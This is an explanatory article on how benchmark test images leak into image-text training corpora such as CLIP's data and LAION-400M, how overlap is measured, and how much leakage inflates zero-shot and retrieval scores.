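# Overlap between image-text datasets and the leakage of test images into training

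## How one dataset comes to contain another, and what counts as leakage

An image-text corpus is a collection of images paired with text, such as captions or descriptions from the web pages where the images appeared. Developers use these corpora to train vision-language models, which match images with text or answer questions about images. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test examples with known answers. A benchmark score is useful because it measures how well a model handles images it was not trained on, which it no longer does if the test images were in the training corpus. This happens regularly because corpora and benchmarks often come from the same few sources.

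Most of the learning takes place in pre-training, a long run over a very large general corpus before any adjustment to a particular task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which was pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP learns to match images to their captions by contrastive training, in batches of 32,768 pairs. The model turns each image and each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar things close together. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls the embeddings of the N true pairs together and pushes those of the N² − N false pairs apart.

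Zero-shot evaluation tests such a model on a task for which it got no labelled examples. To sort photographs of birds, for instance, an evaluator embeds a short text naming each species and gives each photograph the name whose embedding is nearest to the photograph's embedding. "Zero" refers only to examples that developers supplied on purpose, so the test photographs may still have been among the 400 million training pairs, possibly with the bird's name in the caption.

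### How overlap arises

In the simplest case, someone copies one dataset whole into another. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public datasets into a single collection of 185 subsets and 24 million training samples. The source datasets remain available separately, so a developer who trains on both the collection and one of its sources shows the model the same images twice. Overlap is nested when one dataset contains all or nearly all of another.

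Two datasets can also overlap because their makers drew them from the same source. TextCaps consists of some 28,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection of about two million Flickr photographs, with new captions by human writers. Training data taken from OpenImages may therefore include TextCaps test images, depending on which part of OpenImages is used. Two releases of the same dataset can overlap too. The 2017 release of COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs with five captions each, divided the photographs anew and moved most of the 2014 validation images into the training split. Anyone who trains on the 2017 training split and reports a score on the 2014 validation images is therefore largely testing on training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) had to allow for this overlap when comparing the splits.

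Writing new questions about old images costs less than collecting new images, and this causes a good deal of overlap that is hard to see. LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of questions and instructions generated with the language model GPT-4, has about 158,000 entries on about 118,000 COCO images. Two such datasets can use the same images without sharing any text, so comparing their questions does not reveal the overlap. The test questions in one can then be about images used in the other's training questions.

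Web crawls collect benchmark images unintentionally. LAION-400M contains roughly 400 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many benchmarks consist of Flickr photographs, and their makers usually put the benchmark online too, so a crawler can pick up a test image from its original page or from a copy. Publishing a benchmark after the crawl prevents this only if its photographs are also new.

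### Containment and the Jaccard index

Overlap between two sets has two standard measures, and they can give very different impressions of the same case. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined both in order to find web pages that were roughly the same as, or roughly contained in, other pages. For datasets A and B, write |A| for the number of items in A, A ∩ B for the items in both, and A ∪ B for the items in either. Then

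containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard index of A and B = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The containment of A in B is the share of A that is also in B, so swapping the two sets can change the result. The Jaccard index, which Broder called resemblance, is the same in either order.

If a dataset of 80,000 items lies wholly inside a corpus of 24 million, its containment in the corpus is 1. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the size of the union, is 80,000 / 24,000,000, or about 0.3%. Anyone who looked only at the Jaccard index would conclude that the two sets were almost unrelated. But 0.3% is the highest value possible for sets of these sizes, because the shared part cannot be larger than the small set and the union cannot be smaller than the large one. *Accurate Estimators for Improving Minwise Hashing and b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (2011) gives the general limit that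 the Jaccard index never exceeds the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger.

*ROCOv2*, a set of captioned radiology images, has 79,789 images from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the public archive of biomedical articles. *BIOMEDICA* (2025) has 24,076,288 image-caption pairs from the same archive. If every ROCOv2 image were in BIOMEDICA, their Jaccard index would be 0.33%. Two corpora of 24 million items each that shared 160,000 items would also have an index of 0.33%, but their containment would be 0.67% in each direction, compared with 100% for ROCOv2 in BIOMEDICA.

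*LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016), which concerns the search for database columns that can be joined, gives a small example in which the Jaccard index and containment lead to different rankings. The query is the set {Ontario, Toronto}. One candidate lists three Canadian provinces, including Ontario, and the other lists twelve North American places, including both Ontario and Toronto. The Jaccard index is 0.25 for the three provinces and 2/12, or 0.17, for the longer list (the paper prints 0.083, apparently a slip), although the longer list contains the entire query. Containment, the share of the query found in the candidate, is 0.5 for the provinces and 1 for the longer list.

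Counting the shared items takes a lot of computation when the corpora are large, and estimating the overlap from samples requires care. If an auditor draws 1,000 of the 80,000 items and compares them with a random 1% of the 24 million, only about ten will match, even though all 1,000 have a copy in the full corpus. The auditor has to divide the raw match rate of 1% by the fraction of the large corpus that was sampled, which is why the estimators in *Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* (2025) require the sizes of both sets. Searching the whole larger corpus for a sample of the smaller one avoids this correction.

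### Double-counting and leakage

Overlap inside the training data makes the corpus look larger than it is and gives repeated items more weight than the rest. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 700 million images in LAION-2B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, are duplicates. That is a third of the corpus, which leaves something like 1.4 billion different images. The repetition is also very uneven. One picture had more than 5,000 copies, so a model gets it more than 5,000 times in a single pass through the corpus. The same applies to medical corpora built from one archive of journal articles.

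Ramos and colleagues consider repeats within a training set mostly harmless and use the word leakage only for repeats between training and test data. Webster and colleagues have evidence that repeats within a training set can be a problem, at least for image generators. When they gave Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION data, the captions of the most repeated images, it reproduced several of those images outright, and for one it produced the same picture whatever the random starting point. It did not copy other heavily repeated images, so the number of repeats is probably one of several factors that affect whether an image is copied.

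Deduplication, the removal of repeated items within a corpus, can lose information because copies of one image often come with different captions. In *VL-Dedup*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 50 groups of records that showed the same thing and kept one record from each. Of the 187 deletions, between 70 and 141 removed a fact that no remaining caption stated, depending on how strictly one counts.

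Leakage is the presence of test material in training data. A leaked test image may be a perfectly good training example, but the model's score on it no longer shows how the model would do on a new picture. The remedy is decontamination, which removes from the training corpus any items that match test examples. Deduplication alone is not enough, because a corpus with no internal repeats can still contain an entire benchmark.

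### Kinds of leakage

Both measures of overlap need a rule for when two items are the same. Broder could ignore punctuation and formatting and compare the remaining words, but there is no agreed way to simplify images for comparison. Leakage also comes in degrees. The training corpus may contain an exact copy of a test image, which Ramos and colleagues call hard leakage, or a near-duplicate, which they call soft leakage. A near-duplicate is an altered copy (resized, cropped or recompressed) or an almost identical shot of the same scene. Training and test images may also come from the same archive or kind of source without being copies, which is source overlap.

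Source overlap is easy to mistake for copying when images naturally look alike. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched a corpus of figures from medical articles for the images of SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, and examined by eye the 20 test images with the most suspicious matches. Nearly all the matches were scans of the same type, from the same angle, but of different patients, and at most one was doubtful. Photographs and charts cause similar trouble. Wiedmann and colleagues used a single similarity threshold for all their material, which flagged charts that shared a template but showed different numbers and missed some copies of hand drawings.

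Source overlap still matters because a model that has seen thousands of scans from one archive may do better on other scans from that archive than on scans from a new hospital. That would limit how far its score generalizes, and removing copies would not fix it.

Leakage also differs in whether the training data includes the answer along with the test image. In image-only leakage it includes just the image, and in full leakage it includes both. The two are harder to separate in web data, because the captions come from web pages and not from the benchmark. If an image from a bird benchmark appears with a caption that names the species, the caption reveals the answer even though nobody copied the benchmark's label. A caption such as "our weekend in the marshes" does not reveal it.

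Even full leakage may not raise a model's score. Ramos and colleagues found that 789 of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, also occur in its training split, and that 778 of those have a different label there. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, got 29% of the 778 right, against 80% of the whole validation set, evidently because it had learned the training labels, which count as wrong in validation.

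### Leakage rate and flagged share

Reports of leakage give percentages with two different denominators. The leakage rate is the share of test images that occur in the training data. The flagged share is the share of training examples that match some test image. Suppose that 500 of a benchmark's 10,000 images occur once each in a corpus of 10 million. The leakage rate is 5% and the flagged share is 0.005%. If each of the 500 occurs twenty times, the flagged share rises to 0.1% and the leakage rate stays at 5%. Adding 90 million unrelated images to the corpus then cuts the flagged share to 0.01%, but the leakage rate is still 5%.

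Wiedmann and colleagues flagged 1.02% of the images in FineVision as matches to images in 66 public benchmarks, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% in three earlier collections. The Cauldron had the highest rate, but it has only about 2 million images, so about 61,000 were flagged. FineVision has 17.3 million images, so about 176,000 were flagged, almost three times as many despite its lower rate. Neither the rate nor the count measures the share of any one benchmark that leaked.

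### What leakage does to a score

Inflation is the part of a benchmark score that is owed to leaked test examples, and the leakage rate is what enters its calculation. A model's overall accuracy is an average over leaked and clean items, weighted by how many there are of each:

overall accuracy = leakage rate × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − leakage rate) × accuracy on clean items

Subtracting the accuracy on clean items from both sides leaves

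inflation = leakage rate × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on clean items)

In the invented benchmark above, 500 of 10,000 images leaked. Suppose the model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the other 9,500. Its overall score is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 60 = 61%, which is one point higher than its score on the clean images. Radford and colleagues report the same quantity, accuracy on all items minus accuracy on clean items. Ramos and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP trained on LAION data, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They had found a near-identical image in LAION for 2,281 of them. The model scored 67.65% on these and 53.54% on the rest, a gap of 14.11 points. Because the matched images were 4.56% of the set, they raised the overall score by 0.64 points, to 54.18%.

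So a large gap on leaked items can mean a small change in the score. Accuracy on leaked items cannot exceed 100%, so inflation in the invented case could be at most 0.05 × 40, or two points. Leakage of a few percent will not make a weak model look strong, but it can reverse the order of two close ones. A rival that never saw the benchmark and scores 60.5% ranks below the model with 61%, even though the rival is more accurate on clean images.

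The estimate's accuracy depends on the detector. If the detector finds only 250 of the 500 leaked images, the other 250 count as clean and raise the measured clean accuracy to about 60.5%. The estimated inflation is then half a point instead of the true one point. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million pairs.

A gap in accuracy between leaked and clean items does not prove memorization, because leaked items are not a random sample of the benchmark. The pictures that people copy around the web may well be the clear, typical ones that any model would get right, in which case the model in the example might have scored 80% on those 500 images without having seen them. The bias can also lower scores on leaked items. On Kinetics-700, a benchmark of short video clips, CLIP did about 20 points worse on the overlapping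 items. Many of them were black frames from transitions between scenes, which match other black frames and show nothing to recognize.

Ramos and colleagues also scored random subsets of the same size as the leaked ones, which rules out chance variation from small samples but not a difference in difficulty, since a random subset has average difficulty by construction. A better check is a control model that cannot plausibly have seen the benchmark. If it also scores 15 points higher on the leaked images than on the clean ones, only 5 of the 20 points in the example can be attributed to exposure, and the inflation shrinks from one point to a quarter of a point. This assumes that both models find the same images easy to about the same extent. Removing the matching images from the corpus and retraining the model is a more direct test, but it takes much more compute.

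### How auditors find overlap

The easiest way to find overlap is to match shared identifiers, which works where datasets preserve them. BIOMEDICA's records, for example, carry identifiers for both the article and the image, according to *Beyond Captions* (2026). Image hashes are short codes computed from the picture itself. Perceptual hashes change little when an image is slightly altered, so near-identical files still match. Embedding search finds the training images whose embeddings are closest to that of each test image, and with embeddings made for copy detection it also catches crops, rotations and colour changes. Where the training data are secret, auditors can only test the model itself. For example, they can check whether it assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order, since the order should make no difference to a model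 that never saw the benchmark.

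## CLIP and Country211, a test set cut from the same photo archive as the training data

For their 2021 paper on CLIP, OpenAI researchers searched the model's training data for images from 35 benchmarks. They could be sure of finding copies from one of these, Country211, because they had built it from a photo archive that also supplied part of the training data.

### One archive, two datasets

The archive is YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs under Creative Commons licences. Much of its text is useless for training because many titles are automatic file names and many descriptions list only camera settings. Radford and colleagues kept the images that had an English title or description in ordinary language. OpenAI's *The YFCC100M Subset*, a note in the CLIP code repository, gives the number as 14,829,396, about 15% of the archive. These images made up 3.7% of CLIP's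 400 million training pairs. The rest came from other public internet sources, which the researchers searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries.

While developing CLIP, the researchers noticed that it recognized many places, and they made Country211 to measure this by asking a model to name the country where a photograph was taken. They went back to YFCC100M, found 211 countries with at least 300 photographs that had GPS coordinates, and sampled 300 for each. OpenAI's *The Country211 Dataset* divides each country's photographs into 150 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing, which makes 21,100 test photographs. Anyone can still download the benchmark through torchvision, a common computer vision library, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.country211* shows.

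All of Country211's images come from YFCC100M, so its containment in that archive is 1. Its containment in CLIP's training data is lower because of the text filter. If photographs with GPS coordinates passed that filter as often as others, about 15% of the test set would have been in the training data.

### How OpenAI looked for copies

The researchers first tried to find copies with CLIP's own embeddings, which produced both false matches and missed copies. CLIP places images close together when people would describe them in the same way, so two different soccer balls, or two flowers of one species, could be mistaken for copies. It also sometimes gave a low similarity to two versions of the same picture that had been resized by different methods, especially if the picture showed fur or stripes.

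They therefore trained a separate model for the purpose, a ResNet-50, on about 30 million images from CLIP's training data. A program altered each image by cropping, stretching, rescaling, slight rotation, JPEG compression and colour changes, using a randomly chosen resizing method. Training was contrastive, like CLIP's, but with an altered image in place of the caption. In each batch of 1,712, the model had to match every image with its own altered version and no other. By the end, it did this with nearly 100% accuracy. That figure applies only to the kinds of alteration the program made, and pictures on the web change in other ways too, such as when someone adds a frame or a line of text.

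The researchers ran this detector on each benchmark and looked through the closest matches by eye. They then set the lowest similarity threshold that excluded nearly all false matches for each benchmark. They called the test images above the threshold Overlap, the rest Clean, and the whole benchmark All. They measured the zero-shot accuracy of one CLIP model, RN50x64, on the three sets and took accuracy on All minus accuracy on Clean as the inflation.

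The Overlap subset is often small, so a difference in accuracy could be luck. To check this, the CLIP researchers added a binomial test, which assumes that exposure made no difference and that the model should therefore get overlapping images right as often as clean ones. Suppose it gets 60% of the clean images right, and 70 of 100 overlapping ones. The test gives the probability of 70 or more correct answers when each has a 60% chance, which is about 2.5%. With 35 benchmarks, one or two such results would turn up by chance alone, so the researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

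### What the overlap did to the scores

Nine of the 35 benchmarks had no detected overlap. Some, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, contain pictures that people rarely post online. ObjectNet and Hateful Memes contain material created after CLIP's training data was collected. Radford and colleagues took these results as a sign that their detector has few false positives. That evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because someone who sees the matches before setting the threshold, and knows that a benchmark cannot have leaked, is unlikely to choose a threshold that flags its images.

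The median leakage rate was 2.2% and the mean 3.2%. Inflation exceeded 0.1 points on only seven benchmarks, and only two of these gains were statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. A figure caption in the paper lists six significant gains, apparently without the correction. Birdsnap, a benchmark of bird species, had the largest gain, 0.6 points, with a leakage rate of 12.1%. Country211 had the highest leakage rate, 21.5%, or about 4,500 photographs, and gained 0.2 points.

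These figures imply that CLIP did about five points better on overlapping images than on clean ones for Birdsnap, but less than one point better for Country211. Having seen a photograph in training was therefore almost no help in naming the country. Radford and colleagues found that the captions of the copied photographs often did not mention the location. The leakage was mostly image-only, and a model that learns to match images with captions learns little about geography from a photograph whose caption doesn't say where it was taken.

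Another experiment in the same paper, run for a different reason, supports this explanation. The researchers trained one ResNet-50 version of CLIP on only the filtered YFCC100M images and another on an equally large part of the full training set. If they drew that part at random, only about 4% of it came from YFCC100M, and the first model must have seen far more of the Country211 test photographs than the second. But their zero-shot scores on Country211 were 5.2% and 5.3%.

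The result was different when the researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' image embeddings, using Country211's labelled training photographs. The YFCC100M model scored 23.1% and the other 17.3%. Training on the archive evidently gave the first model image embeddings that distinguish countries better, even though its captions did not teach it the countries' names. Copies of test photographs may have contributed, or the model may have learned more from many similar travel pictures, which would be source overlap. The comparison of All with Clean covers only zero-shot accuracy, so it cannot show whether copies contributed to this result.

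Source overlap probably matters more for Birdsnap, where the YFCC100M model scored 19.9% zero-shot and the other model scored 4.5%. The detected copies make up 12.1% of the test set, so they could account for at most 12.1 of the 15.4 points, and only if the YFCC100M model got every copy right and the other got every copy wrong. Radford and colleagues suspect that the archive contains many photographs of birds, a favourite subject of amateur photographers. The 0.6 points of inflation do not include anything CLIP gained from bird pictures outside the test set.

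### Why OpenAI measured overlap instead of removing it

The usual alternative is decontamination before training, which Radford and colleagues agree gives a true held-out score. They object that developers would have to know in advance every benchmark on which anyone might test the model. Each new benchmark would otherwise require either expensive retraining or a score with an unknown amount of leakage. Country211 is an example, since the researchers thought of it only after they had seen what CLIP could do. They could have set aside part of YFCC100M from the start only if they had foreseen wanting a test from it.

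Measuring overlap after training takes less work and can be done for any benchmark. Anyone who wants a held-out score can use the accuracy on Clean. In support, Radford and colleagues cite Kolesnikov and colleagues (2019), who tried both approaches on an earlier image model and found little difference between them.

The main drawback is that the overlap figures depend on the detector and on access to the training data. OpenAI has not released that data, so outsiders have to take its published figures as they are. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette, 2024) tests CLIP on tasks that give a model only a few labelled examples per class. It marks the scores on CIFAR-FS, a subset of CIFAR-100, as affected by leakage, because OpenAI had found a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 that raised CLIP's score. It puts a question mark where OpenAI had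 published no figure, as for COCO. The CIFAR-100 figure is itself doubtful, because the images are tiny and Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the supposed copies were only images of similar small objects, such as birds or planes.

The same approach is easier to check when the training data is public. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) used three public training collections, including a 15-million-image part of YFCC100M. Manual inspection of 1,195 candidate matches confirmed only 15, out of 25,417 evaluation images. The 1,180 rejected candidates show how much a detector's unchecked output can overstate leakage. The paper lists all 15 matches and gives new scores for its own model and two others with those matches removed.

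### How far the small effect can be trusted

One of two weaknesses that Radford and colleagues name in their analysis is the detector's unknown recall, the share of real copies that it finds. Missed copies make the inflation look smaller, but for Country211 the possible error is modest. If the detector found only half of the copies, the true leakage rate would be 43%, and if the missed copies helped as much as the others, the inflation would be a little over half a point instead of 0.2. A more direct check may be possible because OpenAI published the photo identifiers of its YFCC100M subset. If the Country211 photographs can be traced to their identifiers, anyone can count how many were in that part of the training data without using a detector.

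The other weakness is that Overlap and Clean may differ in difficulty. The black frames of Kinetics-700 push the measured inflation down and could hide a real benefit from other leaked frames. On CIFAR-100, the false matches would skew the result if birds and planes were easier or harder to classify than the average object. Country211 probably has a similar problem. The training subset contains only images with English text, so photographs from English-speaking countries are likely to be over-represented in Overlap, and those countries may be easier for CLIP to recognize. In that case, even the 0.2-point inflation could come from easier photographs rather than memorization.

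The published test also covers only one model. The paper's strongest models use a different architecture, the Vision Transformer. A model that memorizes more of its training images could gain more from the same copies.

### The 2024 critique

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives a harsher assessment of CLIP, which had a reputation for robustness, meaning that its accuracy held up well on pictures unlike those of ImageNet. In the paper's tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 76.1% on ImageNet and 35.1% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 59.9% and 60.5%. But on Stylized ImageNet, where a program has repainted the photographs in other textures, CLIP's model scored 12.7% and the ordinary one 20.2%.

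Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP did well on unaltered web pictures because it had seen some of them in training, whereas its training data would not include artificially altered pictures. They called OpenAI's overlap analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that overlapping images have the same distribution as the rest of the test set. They instead removed from the test sets any image too similar to a training image and scored CLIP again. Most of the training data are secret, so they searched YFCC100M for similar images. After the removal, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet, and rose on Stylized ImageNet. The sizes of these changes are shown in a plot but not stated in the text. They concluded that CLIP's robustness was due at least in part to data overlap.

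There are good reasons to doubt this. To find the overlap, they used a CLIP model's image encoder, a method OpenAI had tried and abandoned because it confuses similar subjects with copies. The test images they removed may have been typical examples of their class, which CLIP would find easy, and removing easy images lowers a score even when nothing has leaked. The rise on Stylized ImageNet is another reason for doubt. Removing real copies should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a rise suggests that the removed images were harder than average. The objection about distribution also applies to their method, and Radford and colleagues had already raised it about their own.

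ObjectNet can be used to test whether copied images explain CLIP's robustness without relying on a duplicate detector, because its images are, according to Radford and colleagues, too recent to be in CLIP's training data. It is one of the sets of unaltered pictures on which Wang and colleagues measured robustness. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 39.8% on it, against 35.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50, despite being 16 points behind on ImageNet. Copies cannot explain that result, though they may well explain some of CLIP's advantage on other test sets. Using Google Images, Wang and colleagues found pictures on the web that are similar or identical to some in ImageNetV2, but this does not show that CLIP trained on them.

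The training data could also produce robustness without containing any copies of test images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the YFCC100M images without their captions, then fine-tuned it to classify images. The model came close to CLIP's robustness, and they concluded that this robustness comes mainly from the more varied training images and not from language. The experiment does not show whether the robustness comes from variety in general or from pictures that resemble the test sets. Testing this would require removing the similar pictures and training again. Outsiders cannot do this with OpenAI's 400 million pairs, but they later did it with public web data.

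## Photo benchmarks found inside LAION-400M

Outsiders cannot search OpenAI's 400 million training pairs, but they can search LAION-400M, whose makers published it with an embedding of every image. Ramos and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Osaka, presented such a search at a computer vision workshop in October 2025. They examined 20 splits (the training, validation and test parts) of seven datasets: LAION-400M, ImageNet, COCO, OpenImages, TextCaps, Flickr30k and GCC. Flickr30k has 31,783 captioned photographs. GCC pairs about 3.3 million web images with their alt text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture.

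Two of the overlaps in this group were already known. TextCaps is drawn from OpenImages, and COCO's 2017 training split contains most of the 2014 validation images. A TextCaps photograph with a copy in LAION is therefore also an OpenImages photograph with a copy in LAION, so similar leakage rates for the two benchmarks are not independent findings.

The other overlaps were accidents, and every dataset with both training and test splits had some. About 3% of COCO's 2017 validation images had a near-identical image in COCO's own training data. The figure was about 1.4% for the OpenImages validation and test splits and 0.69% for TextCaps. The OpenImages training split also contained exact copies of about 1.5% of COCO's test and validation images, which is unsurprising because both collections come from Flickr.

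### How the search worked

Ramos and colleagues represented each image by its embedding from CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. They measured the similarity of two images by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. They compared every test image with every training image in small datasets, but for large ones they used Faiss, a library that indexes the embeddings and finds the nearest ones without checking them all. A single index of LAION's 407 million images gave poor results, so they built a separate index for each million. LAION's published embeddings also differed slightly from those produced by OpenAI's code, so they changed how they resized the test images to compensate.

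A pair counted as hard leakage (an exact copy) at a similarity of at least 0.98, and as soft leakage (a near-duplicate) between 0.95 and 0.98. To test these thresholds, the researchers searched for 5,000 Flickr30k photographs among the full set of 31,783, first using the originals and then using versions they had flipped, rotated, cropped, shrunk, blurred or recoloured. The search found every unaltered copy at both thresholds, but it found 8% of the altered copies at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95.

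On this evidence the detector misses most altered copies, so its leakage rates are probably too low. But the 16% may exaggerate the problem, because some of the alterations, such as inverted colours and rotation by 225 degrees, must be rare on the web, while resizing is common. CLIP's embeddings worked well for resized, cropped and horizontally flipped images in a test that only required ranking the original photograph first. This was one reason for choosing CLIP over DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, which was more reliable with colour changes but less reliable with crops and rotations.

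False matches are harder to assess. In the Flickr30k test, the 0.98 threshold produced none, and the 0.95 threshold produced at most 2.08 per 10 million. If that rate is per pair of images, it means about 33 false matches among 159 million pairs, though some of these may have been two shots of the same scene. At the same rate, a search of LAION, which compares each test image with 407 million others, would return about 85 false matches per test image. The true rate in LAION must be far lower, since most test images matched nothing, but nobody measured it. OpenAI had found that CLIP embeddings confuse similar subjects, and Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that their soft matches often show the same person or object in different poses. Some of those are near-duplicates, and others are closer to source overlap.

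### Leakage rates and the earlier OpenCLIP estimate

The developers of OpenCLIP had already looked for benchmark images in LAION-400M by a different method. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used pHash, a perceptual hashing program. It shrinks a picture to a small grey version and applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It then records whether the strength of each of 64 coarse patterns is above or below the median, which gives a code of 64 ones and zeros. The code omits fine detail, so a slightly blurred or rescaled copy often has the same code.

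The OpenCLIP developers counted a test image as a duplicate if its code also occurred in LAION-400M. Most of the ten benchmarks they checked had duplicate rates of about 1% or less. The exceptions were ImageNet-R, with 3.80%, and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes, with 5.15%. The rate for ImageNet-Sketch is probably too high, because drawings usually have plain backgrounds, which often caused false matches. Requiring all 64 digits of the code to match lowers the rates, because an edit that changes even one digit hides the copy.

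| Benchmark | Same perceptual hash (Cherti and colleagues) | CLIP similarity of at least 0.95 (Ramos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.02% | 4.64% |
| COCO | 1.12% | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.30% | 1.81% |
| TextCaps | not tested | 9.60% |
| OpenImages | not tested | 10.67% |

The two methods roughly agree on Flickr30k and differ by a factor of more than four on ImageNet and COCO. Much of the difference comes from what each counts as a match. At the 0.98 threshold, the Osaka detector found copies of 271 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 0.54%, which is about half the hash estimate. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 raised the number to 2,281, or 4.56%. Hashes still match after small edits but not when the camera angle changes, whereas CLIP's embeddings change little between two photos of the same object. So the ImageNet figure in the right-hand column consists mostly of images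 that are very similar to something in LAION, and an unknown share of them are copies.

### What the matches did to zero-shot scores

OpenCLIP's accuracy was 14.11 points higher on the 2,281 matched ImageNet images than on the rest, which raised its overall score by 0.64 points. For the 271 exact copies alone, the gap was 6 points and raised the overall score by 0.03 points. With a 14-point gap, the leakage rate of OpenImages would raise a benchmark score by about 1.5 points, but Ramos and colleagues did not test this.

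Their paper gives the size of the unmatched subset as 2,281, the same as the matched one. This must be a misprint for 47,719, since only that number makes the accuracies on the two subsets average to the overall score of 54.18%. The corresponding entry in their table on supervised classifiers, 36,720, should be 48,320.

The overall score is surprisingly low, almost nine points below the 62.94% that Cherti and colleagues reported for a model of the same type trained on LAION-400M. One possible cause is the wording of the class names, to which zero-shot tests are very sensitive. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues found that an OpenCLIP model recognized none of the horses in the class "sorrel" under that name and 98% of them under "common sorrel horse". The 14-point gap might be different in a test where the model performed better.

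Cherti and colleagues removed the duplicates from their two most affected benchmarks and retested their ViT-H/14 model. Its accuracy went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. They concluded that duplicates were unlikely to affect their results. But they had searched for the duplicates in LAION-400M and trained this model on LAION-2B, a separate collection. Some of the images they removed may never have been in the model's training data, and some that they kept may have been there. The tiny changes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that leakage had little effect.

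### Flickr30k retrieval

Ramos and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP on retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for an image. For each Flickr30k photograph, the model ranked 31,783 captions by how well they matched it. Recall at 1 (R@1) is the share of photographs whose correct caption ranked first, and recall at 10 (R@10) is the share whose correct caption ranked in the top ten.

Over all of Flickr30k, R@1 was 33.22% and R@10 was 64.13%, compared with 45.55% and 79.20% for photographs with an exact copy in LAION. Based on the published rates, only about 0.7% of Flickr30k, or some 230 photographs, appear to have had exact copies, which would inflate the overall R@1 by about 0.1 points. For photographs that met the looser threshold, R@1 was 34.90%, slightly above the overall rate.

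The paper's subset figures are averages over ten random draws of 200 photographs. Results varied much less between draws for exact copies than for unmatched photographs, with standard deviations of 1.19 and 3.14 points. Ramos and colleagues suggest that the model was more consistent on pictures it had seen in training. A simpler explanation is that there were only about 230 exact copies, so each draw of 200 contained mostly the same photographs. Sampling from a pool that size should reduce the variation to about 36% of its usual amount, and the observed ratio is 38%.

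The higher recall on exact copies may well come from exposure during training, but the evidence is weak. Pictures that people copy around the web could also be easier to describe. Ramos and colleagues did not look at the captions that accompany the copies in LAION. Some copies may come from pages that display Flickr30k examples with the benchmark's own captions, in which case the captions would have leaked along with the images.

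According to *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), an image match alone is a misleading sign of leakage because different datasets often pair the same picture with different questions and answers. The paper's filter for training data combines an image comparison with a check for shared wording. When a benchmark has no usable text, the filter uses only images and raises the similarity threshold to at least 0.995. That number is not directly comparable with 0.95 because it is based on a different embedding model.

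### Why copies lowered the scores of supervised classifiers

ResNet-50 did badly on the 789 ImageNet validation images that also appear in the training split, where 98.61% of them have a different label. Ramos and colleagues found that the larger ResNet-152 also did badly, classifying 31.69% of the 789 correctly, compared with 82.83% overall. Both models correctly classified all 11 images whose labels match.

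The conflict comes from how ImageNet's makers collected their pictures. They searched the web for each class, then asked online workers whether the named object was in each picture, without offering other labels. A photograph of a desk with a computer could pass as "desk" in one search and "monitor" in another. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found 797 validation images with a pixel-for-pixel copy in the training split, always with a different label. They concluded that ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. The surviving exact copies are therefore images that two different searches returned, and many show two similar dog breeds or several objects.

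Such pictures are difficult to score whether or not a model has seen them. To separate this difficulty from the effect of leakage, Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training split and retrained a ResNet-50. Its accuracy on the leaked images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The wrong labels it had learned therefore account for about 13 points of the original 49-point gap between leaked-image and overall accuracy, and the remaining 36 points come mainly from the images and their labels. In a subset where experts had listed every acceptable label, 66% of the training labels on the copies were also correct. A much larger model, pre-trained by Google on some three billion images, gained only 2.6 points from the removal.

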